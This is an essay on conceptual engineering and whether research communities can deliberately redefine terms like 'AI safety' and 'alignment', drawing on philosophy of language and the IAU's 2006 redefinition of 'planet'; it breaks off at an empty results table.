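# Whether research communities can deliberately change what alignment terms mean

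## What it means to change the meaning of a word on purpose

"AI safety" and "AI alignment" are names for research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Roughly, "safety" covers preventing harm in general, while "alignment" covers the narrower task of making a system pursue the goals people want it to. Neither phrase has one accepted meaning. Some researchers use "safety" for everything from unfair hiring software to machines that escape human control. Others want to reserve the word for threats to human survival, and a few have abandoned it and coined replacements. Governments have put the word in the names of public institutes and later removed it.

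Several groups use these words. AI existential-safety researchers work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, often use "safety" to mean something they can measure, such as how rarely a system fails on unfamiliar inputs. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, many of which are already happening. Safety engineers use the word as their profession does in aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power. Companies name teams and policies after safety and alignment, and governments write the words into budgets and bills. These groups share a vocabulary partly because they deal with the same systems and meet at the same conferences. Sharing it also helps researchers who work on neglected problems, because a problem gets attention sooner if it goes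 by a name that funders and officials already know.

Funders set money aside for "AI safety" and employers hire for it, so someone has to decide which work counts. That decision also determines what a government AI safety institute is authorized to examine and, once the term appears in a statute, what the law requires.

Languages change constantly without anyone planning it. Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering study whether a person or group can also choose a change in advance and then bring it about.

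### Conceptual engineering and its stages

Conceptual engineering is the work of assessing words or concepts and trying to improve them, instead of only describing how people use them. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, give the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets always count as war. She might be analysing the concept of war that people already have, or making a claim about war itself, much as a biologist makes claims about whales. Conceptual engineers are interested in a third reading, in which she is proposing a concept of war that people ought to have, even if it departs from the present one. Evidence that most speakers refuse to call a cyberattack a war counts heavily against an analysis of the existing concept, but much less against a proposal, since she can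 accept the evidence and reply that the usage should change.

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described "explication", which means replacing a vague concept with one that is more exact and fruitful for a given purpose. One of his examples, retold in Thomasson's *Conceptual engineering* (2021), is "fish". When the word meant sea creatures generally, it was poorly suited to stating biological generalisations, and a narrower concept served biologists better. Changing meanings on purpose is now called "conceptual engineering", a phrase that Chalmers's *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020) traces to Richard Creath's work on Carnap in 1990. The current debate developed around Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018). Much of it concerns politically charged words, such as "woman", "race" and "marriage", where the reasons for a change are moral as well as scientific.

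Chalmers models conceptual engineering on ordinary engineering. People design a bridge, build it, check how well it holds up and make repairs. They can likewise design, implement and evaluate a concept, repeating the process as they go. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) divides the work in nearly the same way, into assessing existing concepts, proposing better ones and trying to bring them into use. Other writers add a first stage of describing the existing concept. *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (de Donato-Rodríguez, 2025) sets out this four-stage pattern.

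Assessing a concept means asking what is wrong with it, and Thomasson describes several kinds of problem. A concept may lead to paradoxes, as "truth" does. It may no longer serve a purpose it once served. Doctors and heirs, for example, need "death" to mark when treatment may stop and inheritance begin, but artificial respiration and organ transplants now require a far more precise concept. A concept may also work well but serve a bad purpose, as with racial slurs. Or a new purpose may require a word that doesn't exist yet, as was once the case with "website". The usual complaint about "AI safety" and "alignment" resembles the one about "death". Critics say these words once made it clear enough which research a speaker meant, but no longer do.

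Someone can design a concept by giving a definition, a set of model cases or a rule about what follows from applying the word. Chalmers considers design fairly easy. Evaluating the concept takes more argument, but philosophers do it all the time. Then somebody has to get people to use the concept.

### The implementation problem

The implementation problem is the question of whether, and how, anyone can deliberately change what a word means. It concerns only the final stage, after someone has identified the word's faults and written a better definition. A committee may do both well and find five years later that people use the word as they did before.

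Chalmers splits the stage into three tasks. The proposer has to use the word in the new way herself, which takes some effort; she has to get other people to do the same; and their new use has to change what the word means. The last task troubles philosophers who accept semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as its history or the usage of experts. Cappelen concludes from this view that speakers have very little control over meaning. Chalmers is less worried, because he thinks that if everyone uses "marriage" as if it covers same-sex couples, it hardly matters for practical purposes whether some historical link still ties the word to its old meaning. He sees more difficulty in getting everyone to use the word that way. He reports that he has occasionally succeeded, mostly with technical terms in small academic communities,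 but says that such attempts fail far more often than they succeed.

The philosopher Delia Belleri has restated the problem so that it does not depend on any theory of meaning. As de Donato-Rodríguez summarises it, her "uptake challenge" is that nobody controls how other people speak. She answers that control comes in degrees and is relative to a goal, so a proposer may have enough for one purpose and too little for another. That seems the right way to approach AI terms, because the people who propose definitions have had very different audiences in mind. Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, warns that an intervention can also produce the opposite of what its author wanted.

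### Stipulation, speaker-meaning and uptake

Koch and colleagues present Mark Pinder's views using the example of a soccer pundit. The pundit tells her audience about a type of fan who never plays but watches every match and knows all the statistics and detailed rules. She announces that she will call such a fan a "statistician", and then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians do.

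The pundit's announcement is a stipulative definition, a declaration that a word will have a given sense from now on in a text, a community or a law. When she then says "statistician", she means a nerdy fan. This is her speaker-meaning, or what she intends to convey on that occasion. In general English, the word still means a person who works with statistics. The audience follows her easily without a theory of meaning.

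Uptake is the degree to which people other than the proposer use a word in the proposed sense. A listener who follows the pundit's argument but then forgets the label has understood the stipulation without taking it up. If he later complains to a friend that the referee is "another statistician", meaning a nerdy fan, there has been a little uptake.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as successfully changing a word's meaning. *Local Conceptual Engineering in a Linguistic Subgroup and the Implementation Problem* (Matsui, 2024) reports Pinder's view that a speaker succeeds if she makes the new sense explicit, uses it, and presents it as a good one, and the hearer interprets her accordingly. Matsui objects that this standard is too weak, because the hearer need not accept the new sense or ever use it, and the speaker may drop it the next day. The objection has force for technical terms.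 By Pinder's standard, an author who opens a paper by stating what she means by "alignment" has succeeded with every attentive reader, even if none of them ever uses the word her way.

### Redefining, defending, qualifying, coining

A community that is unhappy with how a word is used can give it a new sense. Redefinition is attractive because it keeps what already goes with the old word. Chalmers compares "marriage" with "civil union". The new term could serve some of the same purposes for same-sex couples, but it lacked the associations and legal roles of "marriage". People who widened the old word could claim all of these at once. The drawback is confusion while the old and new senses circulate together. Existing users are also an obstacle, because they look to one another for what the word means. Chalmers, drawing on Cappelen, thinks that redefinition is extremely difficult for anyone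 who is not very powerful, very lucky or working in a small community.

Sometimes people deliberately try to preserve a word's meaning rather than change it. Lindauer (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering as Concept Preservation*, argues that conceptual engineers often have good reasons to do this, and that those reasons hold even if Cappelen is right that nobody understands conceptual change well enough to steer it. Someone defending an existing meaning starts with an advantage, because people already use the word that way, but she depends on other people's habits as much as a reformer does. It can also be hard to tell defenders from reformers, because where usage was vague or mixed from the start, each side can sincerely present its own sense as the original.

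Adding a qualifier to a word creates a more specific term and leaves the word itself free for other uses. The philosopher Ned Block thought that people used "consciousness" for several different things, so he wrote of "access consciousness" and "phenomenal consciousness" instead of reserving "consciousness" for one of them. "AI existential safety" works the same way. Anyone who knows the noun can guess the subject, and can see from the adjective that the speaker means a particular part of it. But people shorten long phrases. Once specialists who all know what they mean start dropping the adjective, outsiders can no longer tell which meaning is intended.

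A newly coined word has no earlier users to contradict its inventor. Philosophers have coined terms successfully, including Miranda Fricker's "epistemic injustice", a name for wrongs that people suffer as sources of knowledge. But new words are "expensive", as Chalmers puts it, in that they are harder to get people to use and lack the prestige of an established term. People who use the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-serious name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone, gain clarity but lose a good deal of respectability.

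Burgess and colleagues list two other options, keeping a defective word as it is or no longer using it, neither of which requires a new meaning.

Chalmers holds that the choice between an old word and a new one matters little for theoretical purposes, since a writer can make any given claim with either. He is a pluralist about concepts, so where two are useful he would usually keep both under different names rather than replace one with the other. This is good advice if the problem is ambiguity. It helps much less if the parties are competing for the status or rights that go with a name, because whoever accepts the new label loses them. For example, a different term for their unions would not have given same-sex couples the standing that comes with the word "marriage".

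### How far a change has to spread

Matsui divides implementation into five stages, based partly on how groups have reclaimed slurs. First, everyone uses the word in its old sense. Second, someone begins to use it in a new sense, or proposes doing so. Third, others imitate that person. Fourth, the new sense becomes a convention within a subgroup, forming what Matsui calls a dialect. Fifth, the dialect spreads until it is conventional in the whole community. For a research field's vocabulary, these stages suggest that an attempt can succeed at three levels: the proposer's own texts, the specialist community, and the wider public.

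A writer can change what a word means in their own texts by stipulating a new meaning and using it carefully. Changing it in a specialist community requires other people to cooperate, but the community may be small enough for one person to have some hope of succeeding. Chalmers guessed that perhaps fifty people in the world were working on conceptual engineering, and that a speaker at a conference many of them attended therefore had some chance, though not a big one, of changing how they used the phrase "conceptual engineering".

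*Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (Queloz and Bieber, 2021) describes how medicine and law centralise authority over their terms and train new entrants to respect it. For example, the World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises the International Classification of Diseases, which helps clinicians, regulators, drug companies and insurers change their concepts together. Queloz and Bieber approve of such arrangements in professions that depend on coordinated changes, but would not want them across society. Whoever could control everyone's concepts could abuse that power, and could even shape the ideas of legitimacy on which consent to government rests. A field without a central authority has to rely on persuasion and imitation.

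The wider public is much harder to reach, but Matsui argues that an attempt to change a word's meaning may achieve something even if it never reaches them. Some proposers wanted only a local convention, and even for those who hoped for more, a convention among specialists is still worth having. Burgess and colleagues make a related point about "we". Someone who says we should use one concept instead of another may be addressing every human being, but more often has a limited group and particular purposes in mind.

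The specialist and everyday meanings of AI terms are hard to keep apart. Even when every specialist accepts a definition, a legislator can misunderstand the word by reading it in its everyday sense. Specialists also hear the everyday sense from newspapers and their own employers.

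## Who controls the meaning of a technical term

When a legislator and a researcher use "alignment" in different senses, people tend to say that one of them is using the word incorrectly. That makes sense only if something besides the speaker's intention determines what the word means. Internalists hold that the meaning of a speaker's words depends entirely on her mental states, so a group need only change its members' minds to give a word a new meaning. Semantic externalists, who include many philosophers of language, hold that meaning depends at least partly on things outside the speaker's mind, so on their view changing minds may not be enough.

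### Where externalists think meaning comes from

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives an account of how names refer, which Koch (2018) sets out in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*. First, somebody attaches a name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it, which Kripke calls a baptism. Other people then pick up the name, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A speaker at the end of this causal chain refers to the thing at the beginning, even if much of what she believes about it is false. Kripke also applied the account to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "water", which name kinds of stuff that exist whether or not anyone talks about them. If he is right, what a word means today depends on a past event, which a campaign to redefine the word cannot change.

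Hilary Putnam's best-known argument concerns an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. In Koch's version, it is 1750 and people know very little chemistry. A traveller named Mary lands on a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. She looks at a lake and says there is water here. Koch thinks she is wrong, although she could not have told the two liquids apart. The reference of "water" depends on the chemical nature of the stuff people on Earth have been calling water, whatever Mary believes about it. Putnam extended the theory to the great majority of nouns, because he thought even pencils and bottles might turn out to have a hidden nature.

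Putnam also argued that speakers divide the work of knowing what words apply to. In an example from Ball's *Metasemantic Ethics*, someone who can't tell a chimpanzee from a bonobo can still talk about chimpanzees because she relies on primatologists who can tell them apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour and conjectured that every linguistic community has it.

Tyler Burge put more weight on the community at large. In his example, a patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but arthritis affects only the joints. The patient means to use the word as doctors do and will accept their correction, so he has made a mistake rather than spoken correctly in a private language where "arthritis" covers thighs. Burge found the same deference with "red", a word people can use without scientific expertise. A person who applies it to a neighbouring shade gives in when other speakers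 confidently correct her.

A word's meaning may depend on its history, on the nature of the thing it names, on experts, or on speakers in general. Reformers can reason with experts and, with more effort, with the public, but they cannot change a word's history or the nature of the thing it names.

### Cappelen's argument that nobody is in control

In *Fixing Language*, Herman Cappelen assumes a broad externalism, in which the meaning of nearly every kind of word depends on all of these factors at once, along with patterns of use over time. He argues that speakers' opinions therefore count for little. Everyone who speaks a language could believe that a word applies to some object, want it to apply, and be disposed to apply it, and still be wrong. A reformer who persuades every speaker to use a word differently therefore might not change its meaning.

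Cappelen accepts that meanings change. But to steer a change, someone would have to know how a word's history, experts and patterns of use combine to give it a meaning, and he thinks they combine in ways too messy for any theory to capture. Thomasson quotes him on the information about introductions and chains of communication: "we don't have this information and never will". Even someone who knew all the relevant facts about a word would, in his view, have little power over them. He points out that the American legal system, backed by the police, treated corporations as persons and still failed to change what "person" means.

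Koch turns the worry into an argument with three premises:

1. Externalism is true of many words, including the ones that conceptual engineers typically want to change.
2. If externalism is true of a word, changing its meaning is not within our control.
3. If changing a word's meaning is not within our control, conceptual engineering is not applicable to it.

Anyone who accepts all three must conclude that conceptual engineering can't be applied to the words its practitioners care about. Cappelen accepts the first two and rejects the third. He says people can work out what a word ought to mean without knowing how to change its meaning, just as they work out theories of justice without knowing how to make a society just. Koch replies that a theory can guide people who don't yet know how to carry it out, but not people who know it can't be carried out. This seems right for the vocabulary of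 AI. People define "AI safety" to redirect money and attention, and even an excellent definition can't do that if nobody adopts it.

Cappelen's argument has weak points. Koch observes that Cappelen presupposes his picture of meaning without really arguing for it, and that he declines to define "control", trusting readers to know the English word. How bleak his conclusion is depends heavily on what "control" means.

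Cogburn, reviewing *Fixing Language*, identifies a further problem that affects even successful reformers. If the meaning of "gold" depends on the metal, people can change nearly all their beliefs about gold without changing what the word means. But if meaning depends only on what people are willing to say, a reformer may change the word without changing anything else. Cogburn imagines a government that makes everyone call embryos "human lives". He expects that people would quietly adjust what they meant by "murder" and "killing" and go on behaving as before. Researchers could easily do something similar with "alignment", all adopting a stricter definition and then finding that their existing projects satisfied it.

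### What a group can do over time

Koch rejects the second premise by distinguishing kinds of control. Following William Alston, he separates immediate control from long-range control. A person has immediate control over a light, because she can turn it on in a single action, but only long-range control over her weight, which takes many actions over months to change. Koch also distinguishes individual control from collective control. Voters together control the result of an election, though no single voter does. Combining the two distinctions gives collective long-range control, which humanity has over the climate. A group has this kind of control over an outcome if there is a series of actions, possibly spread over a long time, that would probably bring the outcome about if enough members took them.

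Koch draws on two philosophers who modified Kripke's theory to show that meanings can be under this kind of control. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it. If Mary stays on Twin Earth until she is old, nearly everything she associates with "water" will come from XYZ, so she will speak truly when she says that the lake is full of water. Michael Devitt allows for partial reference during this gradual change. At some point her word refers to H2O to degree *k* and to XYZ to degree 1 − *k*, and *k* shrinks as the years pass.

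Settlers who knew the chemistry could make the same change deliberately. Scientists would publish observations of XYZ under the name "water", doctors would tell patients to drink more of it, and parents would warn children about deep water. Eventually the word would refer to XYZ. A vote would not be enough, because it would not replace the information that people already associate with the word. Mary could not do it alone either, because she would keep hearing the old information from other people.

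The mechanism works best when the old and new senses apply to different things. But reformers often want a word to keep applying to nearly the same things for a different reason, and then contact with examples doesn't determine which sense the word has. Koch argues that the descriptions people associate with a word help to determine which kind it names. Someone who names a species by pointing at an echidna needs a description to make clear that she means the species, since the animal is also a mammal and a vertebrate. Reformers in this position have to change the descriptions as well as the examples, which Koch admits may not be easy.

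A more serious limitation is that a group can have control in Koch's sense and never use it. His definition concerns what would happen if enough members acted, but as the comparison with the climate shows, they may not act. In a divided field, each faction may be too small to have the control that the whole field has. Koch claims only a "modest form of optimism", and his argument supports no more than that. He has shown that externalism doesn't make it impossible to change meanings deliberately, but reformers still have to find enough people who will do it.

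### Settling for less than a new public meaning

Pinder (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, suggests that reformers should mostly aim to change what speakers intend to convey. Externalism is mainly a theory of what words mean in the shared language, so it hardly bears on that aim. Pinder counts it as a benefit that his view often makes conceptual engineering easy in practice. Matsui thinks the view makes it too easy, because a hearer can follow a speaker's new sense without ever adopting it, as in the soccer pundit's case.

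Another objection is that people will say many false things if they use a word in a new sense while its public meaning stays the same. Henne reports this worry of Koch's about "linguistic confusion" in *The Practical Implementation Challenge*. Suppose that "aligned" publicly implies good results, but a company uses it only to mean that a model follows instructions. The company's statement that its model is aligned may then be false, whatever its engineers meant. Jennifer Nado's response to this sort of worry is, roughly, "so what?" Like Chalmers, she thinks that little else matters once everyone uses the word in the new way. That is persuasive when the whole community has adopted the new sense, but much less so when half the audience still hears the old one.

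Jared Riggs (2019), in *Conceptual engineers shouldn't worry about semantic externalism*, argues that if externalism puts meaning beyond reformers' control, then meaning in that sense was never what they wanted to change. They could always define a new sense of "meaning" that covers what they do want to change. This probably describes most people who write definitions for AI research, who would be content if their colleagues used the word consistently. But their colleagues' habits are also hard to change, for reasons unrelated to externalism.

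Sigurd Jorem offers a longer list of options, which Thomasson summarises. Reformers can try to change a word's standing meaning, which is its meaning in the language generally. They can change what speakers mean by it, as Pinder recommends. They can rely on modulation, in which context adjusts a word's sense for the occasion, as when "I don't drink" means "I don't drink alcohol". Or they can construct a different language for their purposes. Jorem argues that feasible options remain even if reformers cannot change the standing meaning.

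AI researchers already use the easier ways of controlling what a term means. An author can define "alignment" on the second page of a paper, and a company can write a glossary for its staff. But these measures work only for people who know about them, and a sentence from the paper may appear in a newspaper or a parliamentary hearing without the definition.

### Deutsch's dilemma

Max Deutsch thinks that externalism is not the root of the problem, because internalists face it too if they hold that public meaning depends on what most speakers intend. There would be far too many speakers to persuade. Deutsch argues that reformers must choose between two aims, and Henne reconstructs this argument in detail. They may try to change the public meanings of words, but there is no known way to do that. Announcing that "dog" now means cats doesn't make it so. Or they may try something easier, such as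 changing what certain speakers mean or introducing a technical term. They can succeed at this, but philosophers have always done it, so it is hardly a new method.

The charge of triviality matters less to AI researchers than to philosophers who advertise conceptual engineering as a revolution in their subject, because AI researchers want a usable vocabulary and don't mind getting it by old methods. They have more reason to care about which changes Deutsch thinks are feasible. He accepts that philosophers can coin a word or give an existing word an additional technical sense, as they did with "grounding". AI researchers likewise gave the ordinary English word "alignment" a specialised sense. If Deutsch is right, adding that sense was easy, but once other people rely on it, anyone who wants to revise it has to change an existing meaning and has no reliable way to do so.

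### Meaning as a set of social rules

Thomasson and Henne both reject the picture of meaning that Cappelen and Deutsch rely on. Thomasson treats words as artifacts, things that people made and can alter. Part of what makes something a fork rather than a comb is that people may properly use it in some ways and not others. Words likewise have functions, and norms govern when a speaker may apply a word and what she may infer or do once she has. If a laboratory calls a model "aligned" after it passes certain tests, and treats an aligned model as ready for release, then the tests and the permission to release it are both part of what "aligned" means there. Changing a word's meaning means changing these norms.

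Thomasson draws on research by Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier on how norms change. A social norm lasts because people expect others to follow it and expect disapproval if they break it themselves. The penalties for breaking a linguistic norm range from embarrassing corrections to rejected articles. A reformer has to change both expectations, and can try to do so through public argument, government orders or the example of trendsetters. She is more likely to succeed if the new norm is close to the old one.

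This gives Thomasson an answer to Cappelen's example of corporations. The legal use of "person" was too far from the ordinary one to replace it, but it took hold among lawyers as a technical sense and has the intended legal effects there. She compares two terms in the American psychiatric manual. "Depression" already had an everyday meaning, and people now say "clinical depression" when they mean the medical one. "Bipolar disorder" had no everyday meaning to displace. An institution can evidently control how a term is used internally and still have little influence on how it is used elsewhere.

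Thomasson recommends the view that meaning consists of norms because it is natural and fruitful for people who want to change words, but she doesn't try to prove it. A committed externalist can reply that she has explained changes in usage but not in meaning. Assessing a definition by its function also requires people to agree first on what the word is for, and Thomasson grants that a word may have several functions, which need not benefit everyone. Some researchers want "alignment" to mark off a technical problem they can work on, while others want it to express what society should demand of AI systems. A definition that serves the first purpose well can serve the second badly.

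Henne uses a similar theory to answer Deutsch. She argues that Deutsch's dilemma depends on treating a word's meaning as a link to things in the world that is distinct from the word's use. If meaning is instead an abstraction from how people draw inferences and correct one another, then people can change a word's meaning by changing those practices. The remaining challenge is the practical one of getting people to change them.

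She has six recommendations for meeting it. A project should start from a problem that users of the word already feel, and those users should take part in it. The new definition should have a clear justification and preserve most of the inferences people already draw. Its supporters should enforce it in conversation, and it helps if an institution or a respected text backs them. Her example is "disability". Activists did much to move the word away from a purely medical conception, which treats the impairment as belonging to the individual, and towards one that also involves society. People still apply the word largely to the same individuals, but if they hear that a student is disabled, they may now conclude that the university should provide wheelchair access.

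Henne uses "enforcement" to mean objecting when somebody draws an inference that the new definition rules out. People already do this with familiar words. If a man says that Toby is a cat and later that Toby is a plush toy, his listener will ask him to take one statement back. Henne warns that none of this guarantees success. It may not even help in a dispute between two communities, because both can follow her advice. Each will correct the other's inferences and can point to a real problem that its definition solves, and each may have an institution supporting it.

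### Choosing the experts

Persuading experts to use a technical term differently may change its meaning if everyone else defers to them, but Ball's paper shows that it can be unclear when the change happens. He imagines arthritis specialists secretly agreeing to extend "arthritis" to diseases of the muscles and bones so that their clinics will make more money. Patients trust their doctors and adopt the new usage. If the deception lasts for decades and the new usage fills the textbooks, Ball thinks the word clearly covers these diseases by then. It is harder to say whether patients who merely defer to the conspirators mean something new before that point.

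The answer depends on what makes someone an expert. On the view Ball calls "power metasemantics", experts are the people who can get others to adopt their usage, so the conspirators succeed. On "virtue metasemantics", experts must know or understand the subject, and the conspirators may fail because they acted from greed instead of understanding. Ball doesn't choose between the two, but he cautions against preferring the second just because it is more comforting, since propaganda and coercion plausibly do affect what words mean.

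In *Social externalism and the implementation challenge*, Bartoli (2025) considers attempts to change the meaning of socially or politically important words. According to de Donato-Rodríguez, she looks at three strategies, all of which face problems: persuading the experts, becoming the experts, and getting ordinary speakers to defer to a different group. The people who propose changes are often those whom the existing concept harms, and if expertise is a matter of power, they tend to have the least of it. Bartoli thinks they may still succeed, but with great difficulty. If expertise is a matter of knowledge, the strategies face a kind of circularity, which she suggests may vindicate Cappelen's scepticism.

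Her argument concerns marginalised groups, and most AI researchers are not marginalised. But her point about power applies to any field in which some speakers have much larger audiences than others.

### Is "alignment" like "water"?

"Alignment" does not look like the name of a natural kind, because whether a system is aligned depends on how it compares with what somebody wants, and people have to decide whose wants count. They also have to decide whether to judge the system by what it is trying to do or by the results of running it. Examining the system more closely would not settle these questions. Looking for a baptism, an original act of naming a sample, does not help much either. The researchers who took up the term were largely concerned with powerful systems that did not exist yet, so they had no sample to point to and had to rely on descriptions.

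A narrow sense of "alignment" could perhaps come to work like "water", which refers to whatever has a certain underlying structure. If systems that try to do what their operators want turned out to share some internal structure, researchers might find that they had been wrong to call certain systems aligned, just as people have mistaken pyrite for gold. That would be a good reason to have a word for the structure, but it would not show that people who had always used "alignment" to mean good results were wrong about their own subject.

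The use of a word can depend on deference even if the word, like "red", doesn't name a natural kind. Journalists and legislators who say "alignment" generally mean to use it as the researchers do. But alignment researchers don't agree about which systems are aligned, whereas the primatologists in Ball's example can tell which animals are chimpanzees. Some researchers use "alignment" for a system trying to do what its operator wants, and others use it for the wider aim of making sure AI leads to good results.

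If expertise is the power to convince, then what a legislator means by a term depends on whose correction she would accept. A legislator who listens to an AI company and one who listens to its academic critics could vote for the same sentence and mean different things by it. On a version of the theory that looks at the whole community, large companies have the advantage because they name the teams and publish the documents that reporters quote. If expertise is knowledge, somebody has to decide who understands alignment best, which seems hard to do without first deciding what alignment is. An engineer who is very good at making chatbots follow instructions is an expert on alignment in one sense of the word but may not be in the other.

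In Burge's case for deference, speakers accept correction because everyone around them agrees. If half the field corrects a speaker one way and half the other, she has no reason to defer to either half. Devitt's idea of partial reference seems to fit her situation better, since her word may partly refer to what each half means by it. That may accurately describe how outsiders use "alignment", but it doesn't help them decide which researchers to follow.

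### What to look for in the cases

Observers can record who uses a word and in what sense, but they can't observe meaning separately from use. An externalist can therefore always reply that usage changed and the meaning didn't. Actual attempts to change a word can still test these philosophers' predictions about usage. The table lists the predictions as tendencies because one surprising case wouldn't refute any of the theories.

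| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen | Results bear little relation to plans, even when the planners are powerful and careful | The same methods repeatedly produce the intended change |
| Koch | Change follows years of joint use, and an announcement alone achieves little | Usage shifts at once on one person's word, or years of joint use make no difference |
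| Pinder and Jorem | Explicit definitions work for the readers who see them, even if public usage stays the same | Readers who have seen the definition keep reading the word in the old sense |
| Deutsch | New words and added technical senses catch on, but attempts to revise an established sense mostly fail | Reformers regularly replace an established sense |
| Thomasson and Henne | Changes succeed when they are small, meet a need that users feel and have authority behind them | Such changes fail, or authorities easily impose remote and unwanted ones |
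| Bartoli, if expertise is power | The side with more credibility tends to prevail, whatever the merits of its definition | Groups with little standing regularly defeat groups with more |

Some of these expectations are compatible. A definition could succeed among a paper's readers, as Pinder expects, and take years to reach the rest of the field, as Koch expects. The views differ more sharply on what happens when a body with formal authority redefines a familiar word. Thomasson would expect quick success inside the institution, and resistance outside it if the new sense is far from the ordinary one. Cappelen would expect no dependable pattern, even when the change is small and people respect the authority.

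## The redefinition of "planet" and experiments on adopting a new definition

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the main professional organisation of astronomers, used its formal authority to redefine "planet", a widely known word, in a way that excluded Pluto. The IAU had advantages that most reformers lack, so the results give some idea of how much a specialist community can expect a definition to achieve.

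### The vote in Prague

The immediate cause of the redefinition was a naming problem. In 2005 astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune with about a third more mass than Pluto (Pearson 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*). The IAU had a procedure for naming small bodies but none for naming a new planet, and its leaders thought they had to decide whether Eris was a planet or a small body before anyone could name it. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, call this a grave error and think the IAU should have changed the naming procedure and left the classification alone.

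A working group set up in 2004 had failed to agree on a definition. Early in 2006 the IAU appointed a new committee, which included historians, writers and educators as well as scientists, and told it to keep its discussions secret. A draft published on 16 August would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's largest moon, as Schilling reported in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*. Eight days later the members in Prague voted for something quite different. Under the definition that the IAU (2006) announced that day, a planet is a celestial body that

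1. orbits the Sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
3. "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Pluto meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it orbits among the many bodies of the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune. Bodies that fail only the third condition are "dwarf planets", unless they are moons.

The majority for this definition was so large that nobody counted the votes. Members rejected the term "classical planet", which would have set apart the eight large bodies while leaving "planet" free for wider use. It got only 91 votes. They voted 237 to 157 to make Pluto the prototype of a new category, but rejected the name "Plutonian objects" for it by three votes.

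### Who accepted the definition

Schoolbooks and encyclopedias soon listed eight planets, and NASA now gives a version of the IAU's definition on its website. But in October 2006 the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), an American professional society, told teachers that planetary scientists "definitely" did not all agree on the definition, and suggested using the dispute to show pupils how science works.

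Some objections were about procedure. Only the 424 astronomers who had stayed until the last day of the meeting voted, according to Space.com's *Pluto Demoted* (2006). Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, complained that this was less than 5 percent of the world's astronomers. Metzger and colleagues, who include Stern, add that the IAU's bye-laws require members to submit scientific motions six months in advance.

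They object mainly to scientists settling a classification by vote. They think researchers should group objects in whatever way best helps explain them, and for people who study mountains, glaciers and atmospheres, what else is in a body's orbit matters less than its geology. After five years of reading the historical literature, they concluded that astronomers had counted moons as planets from the Copernican Revolution until the 1920s. They say planetary scientists returned to that usage around 1960 and have kept it in their research despite the vote.

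Mike Brown, who discovered Eris, defends the definition in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* (2026). He argues that anyone who says the Moon isn't a planet already accepts that a body's orbit matters, because the Moon is round and larger than Pluto, and once had volcanoes. By one of his counts, dropping the orbital condition would add an asteroid, 17 moons of the outer planets and 10 to 200 Kuiper Belt objects to the list of planets. This is a good argument against people who want only Pluto restored, but not against Metzger and colleagues, who accept the Moon as a planet. Both sides also claim to defend the original meaning. Brown appeals to 500 years of common usage, while his opponents say that the public developed the narrower concept in the early 1800s and astronomers accepted it only in the twentieth century.

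It is hard to tell how many scientists reject the definition. Stern told Science Friday in 2026 that planetary scientists had largely "walked away from that IAU decision", but he has campaigned against it for twenty years. In *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026), Paul Byrne, another planetary scientist, says that all the dwarf planets are planets. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also wants Pluto reinstated. He told a Senate committee in April 2026 that NASA was working on papers to reopen the discussion, according to Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet*.

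The IAU therefore changed the official list and what children learn, but not how some of the people who study planets most closely use the word in their work. The redefinition may also have done some damage. Metzger and colleagues cite Lisa Messeri's suggestion that the vagueness of "planet" had been useful because it let different groups of researchers discuss their work without agreeing on a definition. Owen Gingerich, who chaired the IAU's definition committee, wrote in 2007 that trying to define the word had been a mistake.

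### Teaching adults the new definition

In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tried to change ordinary people's concepts of "planet" and "dinosaur" to match those of experts. The "planet" group had to narrow their concept, while the "dinosaur" group had to widen theirs because most palaeontologists now count birds as dinosaurs.

People who have just read that Pluto isn't a planet can guess what answer the researchers want, so a simple before-and-after survey wouldn't show much. Landes and Reuter instead used what they call a masked time-lagged method, in which participants read an explanation in one survey and later took another that seemed unrelated. The second survey came from a different account and looked different, and the researchers placed the real question fourth among five, with the others on subjects such as trees or Taylor Swift.

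In December 2022 the researchers recruited 730 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and gave each one of four explanations. Each concept had a text of about 200 words, which took a minute or two to read, and a longer version with pictures. The "planet" text quoted NASA's version of the IAU definition and a BBC explanation of why Pluto doesn't meet it. The illustrated version compared Pluto with Earth and with similar objects beyond Neptune, and showed how cluttered Pluto's orbit is. Of the 730 participants, 560 took the second survey, and the researchers excluded 12 who had guessed its purpose. A control group of 361 people took the second survey without reading anything first. The median gap between the two surveys was 5.1 hours, and the longest was about three days.

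Each participant answered one of three kinds of question. Some completed a sentence beginning "Pluto is" or "Dinosaurs are". Others listed three characteristics that came to mind. The rest picked out the planets from four items that included Pluto, or the dinosaurs from four items that included a seagull. Landes and Reuter counted answers that conflicted with the experts' view, such as those that called Pluto a planet or dinosaurs extinct.

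| Task | "Planet" | "Dinosaur" |
|---|---|---|
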